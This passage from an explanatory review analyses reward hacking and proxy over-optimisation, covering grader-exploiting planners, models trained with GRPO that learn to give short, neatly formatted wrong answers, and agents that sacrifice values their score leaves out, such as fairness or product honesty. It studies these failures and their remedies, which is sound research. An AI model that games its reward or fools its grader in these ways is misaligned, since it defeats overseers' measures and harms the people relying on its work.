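The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). Best-of-n sampling comes close to this limit when n is large, because its KL is then roughly log n and the largest of n normal draws is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

The data used to train the proxy set a second limit. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and the agent has no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given question, the two limits together are

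average gain ≤ σ√( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

When K exceeds the logarithm, the agent is optimising harder than its data can support. More data raises this limit slowly. When p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by only 37 percent.

They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the best gold reward achieved grew with the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.992 (where 1 is a perfect fit). Growth with log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but growth in proportion to M fitted much less well (0.571). The pattern largely held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

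This result explains why the gain levels off, but not why it turns into a loss. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, provide that part. If λ is the strength of the penalty on KL, the model that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by

e^(proxy reward/λ) = e^(true reward/λ) · e^(error/λ)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The error therefore acts exponentially. With λ at 1, an answer that the proxy overrates by one point gets 2.7 times the weight it should have relative to a correctly rated answer. With λ at 0.2, it gets 148 times the weight. A weak penalty thus turns modest errors into large changes in behaviour. The same formula shows that averaging several proxies removes their independent errors but leaves the ones they share.

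*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) takes the argument furthest. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while an agent that behaves randomly is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. How worrying this is depends on whether real environments meet the conditions. The paper argues that complex ones do, and that its results cover any objective that current industrial training produces.

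### How far this applies to ethics scorers

None of these over-optimisation curves comes from an ethics scorer. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues used models of general preferences between answers, with a larger model in place of human judges. Karwowski and colleagues used random rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues came closest, with a reward model trained on safety judgements, but they graded the results with the same model, so they could not detect its errors.

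There is less direct evidence on ethics scorers. The test with a perfect scorer in the Jiminy Cricket games showed that a scorer's errors matter, but only for one weak agent with a short list of commands. To plot how the agent's choices change as it searches through more options, researchers would have to keep the scorer fixed and have people judge those choices.

The selection effect follows from the arithmetic for any imperfect scorer, so it doesn't need testing. It is unclear how soon, if at all, a wider search would make an agent with an ethics scorer behave worse. The limited range of a probability should reduce this risk, but the freedom to reword an action should increase it.

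### Turner's argument against maximising a verdict

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the problem lies in the design and that a more accurate grader cannot fix it. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner considers systems in which one part proposes plans and another, the grader, rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader predicts how many each plan will produce. If training works perfectly, the part that proposes plans aims for the highest possible rating. A plan that fools the grader into predicting a vast number of diamonds gets a higher rating than one that produces a realistic number.

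The agent then has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes. The design is safe only if the grader misjudges none of the plans the agent could think of, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Turner's alternative is an agent that values diamonds themselves. It may still estimate how many diamonds a plan will yield, but a plan that merely fools its estimate won't get it the diamonds it wants, so it has a reason to avoid such plans. Similarly, someone who wants an enjoyable holiday isn't trying to find the trip that merely sounds most enjoyable.

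Some critics reply that capable agents need to plan, which means comparing options by their estimated value. Turner answers that an agent can plan without making a high rating its goal.

A more serious reply is that Turner compares an imperfect grader with perfectly instilled values. Training might produce an agent that values something slightly different from diamonds, and its search for the best plan would then go wrong in much the same way. The agent would see no deception in the plan it chose, even if its designers considered that plan a disaster. Turner responds that the two designs still differ when everything goes right. An agent that values diamonds makes diamonds, while a perfectly trained planner may still try to fool its grader, even if the grader cares about diamonds.

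The response is sound, but nobody has a reliable way to give an agent the values its designers intend. Until someone does, the practical choice is between two designs that can both fail, and the argument doesn't show which fails more often. Critics also point out that designers can retrain a grader as they discover its mistakes. An agent that considers only two or three plans searches less, but its safety then depends on where those plans came from.

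For agents with an ethics scorer, the argument applies most strongly if training rewards the agent for low estimates of wrongness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, argues more generally that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper's output is its training signal than if its goal is largely independent of that output. An agent that learned only to win the game, with the scorer applied when it chooses a command, has had no training in how to fool the scorer. It can still pick a command that does so, such as "borrow the key", but only if that wording happens to be on its list. An agent that loses reward whenever the scorer rates a command as wrong can learn to add such wordings to the list.

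## What happens to values the score leaves out

A score can omit something that people care about, because it is hard to measure or because nobody thought of it. If resources are limited, an agent that maximises such a score may sacrifice the omitted value to get more of what the score measures.

### Why missing features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world by n features, such as health or leisure, and assumes that people want more of each. True utility, which measures how good a state is for people, depends on all n features, but the proxy leaves some out, and these are the unmentioned features. Every feature uses resources from a limited budget, and each has a lowest possible value.

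They prove that if the agent settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of these features were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources. The agent could use those resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the original state did not maximise it.

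The proof needs every feature to cost something. If keeping a missing feature were free, the agent would gain nothing by lowering it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. True utility is highest, at 20, when each feature is 5.

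The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, because diversity and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose the platform starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, a total of 16. As it shifts attention evenly towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. In the paper's own simulation, the designers eventually ended up worse off whichever two features they put in the proxy.

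### Happiness without beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a smaller example. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and the feasible states are those that satisfy

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state splits the budget equally, with 2^x = 2^y = 10. This gives x = y = 3.32 and a true utility of 6.64.

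Suppose beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises happiness alone. It ends with y at 0 and x at about 4.25, where 2^x = 19. The table shows one route to that point from (3, 3).

| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Beauty down to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Beauty down to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Happiness at its maximum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

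The agent does some good at first because the starting state leaves a fifth of the budget unused. After that, it can increase happiness only by reducing beauty, and each further gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. Giving up the last two units of beauty adds only a quarter of a unit of happiness.

If the same agent starts from (2, 2), it ends at the same point, but true utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The two cases have the same proxy and final state, and differ only in how much utility people had at the start.

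### When the missing features matter enough

Driving a feature to its minimum is not always a mistake. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Spending everything on y maximises both the proxy and true utility, even though it drives x to its minimum. Showing that maximising a proxy does harm therefore requires a further condition on what people value.

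Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition called compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that reach that level and fit the budget must be closed and bounded, even when the features' lower limits are ignored. A large enough change to a state in any direction therefore either exceeds the budget or brings utility below that level.

They prove that this condition holds exactly when maximising every incomplete proxy will push true utility below any given level, provided that the lowest possible value of a missing feature is low enough. If beauty could fall to −10 in Neth's example, the agent would end with happiness at 4.32 and true utility at −5.68.

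Neth considers compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso about lowest values. The happiness example satisfies compactness, but the agent that starts at (2, 2) leaves people better off because beauty cannot fall below zero.

The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If utility can't fall below some level, every state has at least that much utility. For that level, the set in the definition contains every state the budget allows, and it is unbounded because the definition ignores the features' lowest values. Neth applies the logistic function σ to x + y, which squeezes utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states. The best state is still (3.32, 3.32) and the agent still ends in a corner, but compactness no longer holds. The condition therefore depends on which numbers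 represent the ranking, so it doesn't capture what makes the proxy harmful.

Neth proposes two replacements:

- Minimal Balance holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. It follows that a state that maximises the proxy is never the best one available.
- Actual Balance holds if some unmentioned feature is above its minimum at the start, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. It follows that maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

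In the happiness example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the agent starts. Actual Balance holds if the agent starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails if the agent starts at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

The new conditions also require less of the utility function than Compactness, which depends on the function's numerical values, as the logistic example shows. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from worse to better, and Minimal Balance requires only knowing which states are best. Someone who doubts that value comes in exact amounts can therefore accept both.

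Given the theorem, Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion that Neth draws, so the argument is only as good as the case for that condition. Neth defends it on the grounds that the world is already somewhat well-rounded. An academic department that maximises its publication count may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all. This is persuasive for values that people already enjoy in reasonable measure, but weaker where things start out badly, as at (2, 2).

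All of these results describe the state that the agent approaches in the long run, not how soon true utility starts to fall or how close a real agent would come to that state. An agent that started at (3, 3) and stopped when the budget ran out would have done only good. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020), which summarises the referees' opinions, lists doubts about how far the results apply to real settings.

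### Agents that partly share the goal

The model also assumes that the agent responds only to the proxy. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studies an agent that has partly absorbed its designers' goal. It builds on 1991 work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

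Let w be the weight that the designers place on some quality of the agent's work, r the weight it has in the evaluation, and λ the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the weights were

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

If λ lies between 0 and 1, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured quality, but not necessarily none.

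If an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally important qualities, and each quality improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, an even split is best. When the evaluation covers only the first quality, and w and r are both 1, the agent splits its effort 80 to 20 at λ = 0.5 and 99 to 1 at λ = 0.9. It abandons the second quality completely, as in the original theorem, only at λ = 1.

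The shortfall is also smaller if effort on the measured quality improves the unmeasured one. A careful proof, for example, tends to be more accurate and easier to follow. Wang and Huang point out that some shortfall remains unless the two qualities go together perfectly.

They expect the problem to grow as agents use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and a pair can fail even if each tool works well alone. If a fixed share of pairs needs separate checks, the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Evaluation budgets that grow more slowly will then cover a shrinking share of the checks needed. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the share of pairs needing checks stays fixed. If most tools rarely affect one another, the shortfall will grow much more slowly.

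### Forgotten values and misjudged ones

A proxy that includes every feature people care about can still be unsafe, because it can trade those features against each other at the wrong rate. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every such feature. An agent that maximises one of these proxies ends on the Pareto front, the set of states in which no feature can improve without another getting worse. It may end anywhere on the front, and Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on it.

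One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Even with accurate figures for both, it can end up buying the cheapest ingredients and serving as many meals as possible to thoroughly dissatisfied customers if its proxy values meals highly enough.

The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely one is. In Neth's example, the agent abandons beauty only if the weights are very wrong, with the proxy counting happiness at least 19 times as much as beauty. If the proxy counts happiness twice as much, the agent ends at about (3.74, 2.74), where true utility is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible. Leaving beauty out lowers true utility by 2.40.

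A model of a household's shopping gives an exact formula for the cost of wrong weights. It comes from a post by Jobst Heitzig and Simon Dima in the series that Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, assembled with several colleagues. An agent divides a budget among goods, spending a fraction f₁ on the first good, f₂ on the second, and so on. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the goods' true weights, scaled to add up to 1, the household's utility is

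u = p₁ log f₁ + p₂ log f₂ + …

apart from a constant that depends on prices and the size of the budget. The logarithm means that each further pound spent on a good adds less than the one before. The best plan spends on each good in proportion to its weight, so that every f equals the corresponding p.

An agent that has estimated weights q instead will spend in proportion to q. The utility lost is the difference between the two plans:

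loss = Σ p log p − Σ p log q = Σ p log(p/q)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true weights from the estimated ones. The table shows the loss for two equally important goods as the agent's estimated weight for the second shrinks.

| Estimated weight of the second good | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.61 |
| 0.0001 | 3.91 |
| 0 (forgotten) | No limit |

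A moderate error in the estimate causes very little loss. As the estimate approaches zero, the loss grows without limit, because the agent spends almost nothing on the good and the logarithm of that amount falls towards minus infinity.

The loss is unlimited because of the logarithm, which suits goods such as food and water that nothing else can replace. In Neth's example, utility is a plain sum and beauty cannot fall below zero, so forgetting beauty lowers utility by 2.40 and no more. The harm from forgetting a value therefore depends on whether people can do without it.

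Heitzig and Dima also simulated agents with random errors in their weights. With moderate errors, spending plans that the agent ranked higher were better on average, all the way to the top. When they tripled the spread of the errors on a logarithmic scale, so that estimates were often wrong by a factor of 20 or more, plans improved with rank up to about 950 out of 1,000, where 1,000 is the highest, and then became sharply worse. In this model, an agent can safely maximise a proxy with roughly correct weights, but doing so becomes dangerous if the proxy gives some of the goods almost no weight.

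### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the agent may follow any policy, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. A proxy that scores some policies above others but omits anything that affects the true ranking is therefore hackable.

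Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy gives one point each for the attic and bedroom and none for the kitchen. Across the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean, the proxy never ranks two sets in the opposite order to the owner. A proxy that counted only the attic would be hackable, because cleaning the attic would score 1 and cleaning the other two rooms would score 0, although the owner values these at 1 and 2.

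Allowing the robot to act at random is enough to make the proxy that counts two rooms hackable too. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and cleans nothing else. This policy is worth 0.5 on average, both to the owner and on the proxy. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 on the proxy, so switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the proxy score but halves the value to the owner.

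The general proof uses the same geometry as the example with chores and thefts. The proxy and the true reward rise fastest in different directions, so every region of policies, however small, contains a step that raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those with almost no randomness, therefore doesn't rule out such steps.

Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies that do not all behave alike, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result applies to an agent that uses argmax and takes one fixed action in each situation, if its world is finite, but not to the Jiminy Cricket agents, which chose commands at random with a Boltzmann policy.

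The theorem does not imply that an agent maximising a hackable proxy will hack it. For example, such an agent would not clean half an attic on average when it could clean two whole rooms. The definition of hackability also counts excellent policies that score badly on the proxy, which the agent is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) adapts the definition to scores that combine several rewards. Such a score counts as hacked if, for every policy with the highest score, there is another policy with a lower score and a higher true reward. The cleaning robot's proxy is not hacked in this sense, because cleaning the kitchen takes nothing away from the other two rooms, and one of the highest-scoring policies cleans all three. The proxy in Neth's example is hacked, because happiness and beauty compete for one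 budget. The agent ends at (4.25, 0), although (3.32, 3.32) has a lower proxy value and a higher true value.

### A scorer that detects harm but not unfairness

None of these theorems is about ethics scorers, so applying them to one is an inference. Suppose an agent schedules free repairs for two streets and has 12 hours to fill. A repair takes one hour on the near street and two on the far street, and each repair earns one point. The ethics scorer detects harm but doesn't measure unfairness, so it gives every schedule the same low estimate of 0.02.

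| Near street | Far street | Task value | Harm estimate | Score at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 repairs | 0 repairs | 12 | 0.02 | 11.8 |
| 8 repairs | 2 repairs | 10 | 0.02 | 9.8 |
| 4 repairs | 4 repairs | 8 | 0.02 | 7.8 |

The agent gives every repair to the near street. Increasing the weight on ethics does not change this, because it lowers all three scores by the same amount. If we measure fairness by the number of repairs on the worse-served street, the agent has minimised fairness, as the theorem predicts.

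Suppose the two streets currently receive 8 and 2 repairs, and the residents would think any schedule that gives one street no repairs is worse than the current one. Actual Balance then holds, and switching the agent on leads to a worse outcome than leaving it off.

Adding fairness to the score helps only if its weight is large enough. Each repair on the far street means two fewer on the near one, a net loss of one point. If the designer adds half a point for every repair on the worse-served street, the agent still makes all its repairs on the near street. If the designer adds two points, it serves both streets equally. The switch is abrupt because the trade-off between the streets is constant. If the trade-off became steeper as fairness increased, as in Neth's example, even a modest weight would secure part of the missing value.

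The inference is strongest for agents that can move time or money freely between purposes. An agent in a text game usually picks from a short list of options, and the highest-scoring option may leave fairness at any level from best to worst. A language model may also have learned to give fairness some weight during its general training. It would then resemble the agent Wang and Huang describe, which neglects an unmeasured value but does not abandon it.

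A designer can reasonably hope that a harm scorer will catch most unfairness indirectly among acts like those in its training data, since many unfair acts hurt someone. Relying on this is less safe once an agent searches for high scores, because the unfair acts that still score well are the ones that don't look harmful. Neth points out that a correlation between a proxy and a value can vanish under optimisation. The theorem helps to explain why: the agent takes resources from whatever the proxy omits.

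Including a fairness classifier also does not guarantee that the score will measure fairness well. Mujtaba and colleagues trained one whose alarms were nearly all false, so an agent that relied on it would learn little about which of its options were unfair.

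## How adding scores can mislead when each score is sound

An agent that adds its scores together can choose badly even when every score is accurate and the designer has left nothing out. There may be good options that no choice of weights would select, and very different results can have the same total.

### The option that no weight selects

An agent has three options, each with a task score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. The pairs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the Pareto front, because switching between any two raises one score and lowers the other. Many people would choose (0.45, 0.45), the only option that scores above 0 on both.

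Suppose an agent has three options. The first scores 1 on the task and 0 on ethics, the second scores 0 on the task and 1 on ethics, and the third scores 0.45 on both. If the task has weight w and ethics has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so a weighted sum never selects the balanced option. Multiplying the scores gives 0, 0 and 0.2025, and taking the smaller of each pair gives 0, 0 and 0.45, so either of those rules selects the balanced option.

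The straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), and the balanced option lies just inside it, in a dent in the front. If the option were at (0.55, 0.55), it would lie outside the line, and any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) states the general rule that a weighted sum can find solutions only on the convex part of the front, where there are no dents. *Scalar reward is not enough* makes the same objection to training an agent on a weighted sum of rewards.

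The key example can have such a dent. When asking for the key was worth 5 points, the agent asked at any weight between 5 and 62.5. If asking were worth only 0.9 points, no weight would make the agent ask. It would steal at weights below about 11.8 and wait at higher weights.

How often this matters depends on the shape of the Pareto front. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that in convex problems a designer can reach the whole front by trying different weights, and that no other method can beat a well-chosen weighted sum. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) proved that weighted sums generally miss part of the front when a simple linear network is too small to learn all its tasks well. The missed solutions are often the balanced ones. In a large enough network the tasks don't compete, so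 there is no trade-off.

Hu and colleagues suggest randomising between solutions as a remedy. Tossing a coin between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced option on both scores. This is reasonable for prediction errors, where the average is what counts. But an agent that tossed this coin would act unethically half the time, much as the mixture of game policy and classifiers would kill someone about one time in five.

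### Different results, same total

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "profile aliasing" for another way that adding scores loses information. Suppose a model earns one point each for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. A correct answer that fails on format and length gets the same total, 1, as a wrong answer that gets only the format right.

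The composite score has the same problem. At w = 10, asking for the key earns a score of 5 − 1 = 4. A theft worth 8 points with a wrongness estimate of 0.4 also earns 8 − 4 = 4, so the agent has no reason to prefer asking.

Some training methods lose even more information. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common way to train language models, the model writes several answers to the same question. Training makes an answer more likely if its total is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. The size of the push is the answer's advantage:

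advantage = (total − group average) / group standard deviation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better answer earns both rewards instead, the advantages are the same, so training pushes the model no harder towards meeting both goals than towards meeting one.

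Their method standardises each reward separately before adding them, which doubles the advantage of an answer that earns both. In a test of calling software tools, it raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and its use of the correct format from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. But in mathematics, the model still learned to keep its answers short before it learned to answer correctly.

### Total reward up, accuracy down

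Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on 10,000 mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to rewards for accuracy, format and length. The format reward required a block of reasoning followed by an answer. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where the model had to stop.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rewards for format and length together rose by about 0.70, outweighing the 0.17 drop in accuracy. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, each worth two points out of three. Seriously attempting a hard problem was riskier, because a model that ran out of space could lose all three rewards.

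Once most answers are of this kind, the model has trouble recovering, because GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if the model writes one, and few groups now contain any.

The researchers' remedy is to change the weights during training. For each reward, they track how far its average lies below the average of all the rewards, how much it varies, and whether it has recently improved. They turn each measure into a factor, multiply the three factors, and rescale the results so that the weights average 1. The factor for lagging behind is

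S = log(1 + e^(5 × shortfall))

Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, and format and length average 0.9 each. The overall average is 0.67, so accuracy has a shortfall of 0.47 and the other two each have a shortfall of −0.23. If the other factors are equal, the weights become 2.45 for accuracy and 0.27 each for format and length. A wrong answer with full marks for format and length now scores 0.55 instead of 2, and a correct answer with zero for both scores 2.45 instead of 1.

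The table gives the model's average results on three sets of mathematics problems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics than before, but it also produced the highest mean score, which is the quantity this training was meant to maximise. The adaptive weights did better only if a correct answer matters more than a tidy one. Nearly everyone would agree that it does, but the designers had not weighted the scores to reflect it.

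Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other scores, which gave an accuracy of 45.92, still below the untrained model. This was a weak test of whether a better fixed weight would have been enough, because a correct answer with no other merit scores 1.5, the same as a wrong answer with the right format and length.

The gain from adaptive weights also depends on the training method. With PPO, an older method that does not compare answers within a group, accuracy was 54.34 with equal weights and 57.79 with adaptive weights. With the method from Liu and colleagues, it was 52.54 and 57.24. Most of the 23-point gain in the main experiment therefore came from repairing damage specific to GRPO. These results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences could be partly luck.

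The gain from adaptive weights depends on how much the rewards diverge. When the researchers rewarded helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, adaptive weights raised the model's overall score only from 78.92 to 79.50. Rewards for correctness and for citing sources diverged more easily. In one case, the correct answer was Rob Davies, and a model cited the document that contained his name but wrote a fluent description of a government department without naming him.

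### Why the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* proves that this kind of failure can occur even when both rewards are legitimate. The theorem covers symmetric rules, such as a plain sum of two yes-or-no rewards. These rules give a correct but long answer the same total as a wrong but short one.

The proof considers a model that can take an easy route or a hard one, or do something useless. The easy route always earns the brevity reward, and with probability η (eta) the answer also happens to be correct. The hard route earns both rewards with the same probability η. Otherwise, it earns the correctness reward alone with probability ρ (rho), and nothing if it fails. If f(1, 0) is the total for earning one reward and f(0, 0) the total for earning none, the easy route's average lead is

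(1 − η)(1 − ρ)(f(1, 0) − f(0, 0))

When η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the plain sum averages 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 for the easy route and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.01 for the hard route. The easy route scores 0.09 higher, which matches the formula, even though it produces a correct answer only 10 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the hard route.

The theorem shows that if η and ρ are both below 1, that small lead is enough for GRPO's average update to eventually make the model take the easy route almost every time, wherever it starts. In one calculation, the model began by taking the hard route 45 percent of the time and the easy route 5 percent. After about 10,000 updates, it took the easy route 99 percent of the time.

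Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wants. If the designer weights correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the hard route scores 0.83 and the easy route 0.19. If the two matter equally, the easy route is better and the model has learned the right thing. The theorem is therefore a warning to designers who add rewards they don't value equally.

On problems the model can't yet solve, GRPO can cancel the effect of giving the easy reward a smaller weight. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, only one of them short, and brevity has a weight of 0.1. The short answer's total is 0.0875 above the group average, and the standard deviation is 0.033. Its advantage is the first number divided by the second, or about 2.6. With a weight of 1, both numbers would be ten times larger and the advantage would be the same.

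### Credit for brevity only when the answer is right

The remedy in *Multi-Reward Hacking* is a gate, which counts the secondary reward A only if the model has earned the primary reward P:

total = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer scores 0.5 and a short correct answer scores 1. In the example above, the easy route now averages 0.1 and the hard route about 0.51. The paper proves that GRPO's average update then settles on the hard route for any positive λ, if the hard route sometimes succeeds and the two rewards are not always earned together.

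The researchers tested this on Qwen3-4B with two secondary rewards, one for answers under 200 tokens and one for negative answers. Only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative answer, so the second reward imitates a flaw in a grader. In the table, "solved" is the share of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Rule | Solved, brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Share of answers correct and short | Solved, negative-answer reward |
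|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 | 0.616 |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

Under the equal sum, the model stopped reasoning and guessed in about nine tokens. The gate kept most of the accuracy and shortened the answers by 44 percent. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 avoided the collapse with the negative-answer reward on this model, but not on a smaller one, where the share of problems solved fell to 0.040. With a much larger model of 30 billion parameters, the equal sum seemed safe for most of the run, but then accuracy fell to 0.044, compared with 0.708 when training on correctness alone. A designer who stopped checking early would have missed the collapse.

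The minimum's failure is surprising because it gives no credit for a short wrong answer, so the theorem does not apply to it. Here it rewards only answers that are both correct and short, yet the gate produced more of them (0.332 against 0.205). This is probably because the minimum also gives no credit for a long correct answer, so a lucky guess is the easiest way to earn any reward, and the model never learns to solve the problem properly before shortening the solution.

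Liu and colleagues tested an earlier form of the gate on a model with 7 billion parameters. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. When they instead rewarded a short answer only if it was correct, accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with their method. The share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent, because the model now used extra length when it needed to.

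In the Qwen3-4B test, the model trained with the gate solved about 5 percentage points fewer problems than the one trained on correctness alone. Someone also has to decide which reward comes first. *Multi-Reward Hacking* automates this decision by training a copy of the model on each reward separately and choosing the reward that changes the model least, on the theory that a large change suggests a shortcut. This method picked correctness every time, but according to the paper, a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

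### When sounding ethical is the easy reward

These experiments used mathematics, code and questions with sources, not ethics scorers, so applying their results to an agent with a composite score is an inference. The conditions for the problem seem common, though, because an agent can nearly always earn a good ethics score by waiting, offering to consult someone or describing its plan in considerate words, while completing the task may be hard. Training on the sum could then produce an agent that sounds ethical but accomplishes little.

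The reverse could happen where the task is easy and acting well is hard. A sales agent might close most sales by leaving out a product's defects, while persuading customers honestly would take much more skill. Training would then favour dishonest sales. Designers can't assume they know in advance which reward is easier. Correctness was harder than format in the mathematics experiments, but *SAW* (2026) found that correctness reached its ceiling first when a model learned to call software tools.

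The text games are only weak evidence either way, because their agents learned by Q-learning and a penalty does not reward sounding considerate.

Adaptive weights would also carry a risk, because they reduce the weight of any reward that is already high and steady. If an agent behaved well almost all the time, its ethics weight would fall, perhaps to something like the 0.27 in the example above, and each wrong act would lower its composite score by less. A designer could prevent this by setting a minimum ethics weight.

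### What each rule lets an agent trade

The example of the key shows how the rules differ when the stakes are high. Suppose stealing the key is worth 80 points, asking is worth 5 and waiting is worth 0. Acceptability is 1 minus the wrongness estimate, which gives 0.3 for stealing, 0.9 for asking and 0.98 for waiting. The gate here puts ethics first by giving an option 1 plus its task value if its acceptability is at least 0.61, and 0 otherwise.

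| Rule | Steal | Ask | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 10 | 73 | 4 | −0.2 | Steal |
| Product | 24 | 4.5 | 0 | Steal |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | Ask |
| Gate on ethics | 0 | 6 | 1 | Ask |
| Strict priority for ethics | 0.3, then 80 | 0.9, then 5 | 0.98, then 0 | Wait |

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues against using weighted sums to train language models, because a high score for usefulness can offset a severe violation. It recommends hard limits that no amount of usefulness can outweigh, and separate reports of each score so that people can see which value the model gave up.

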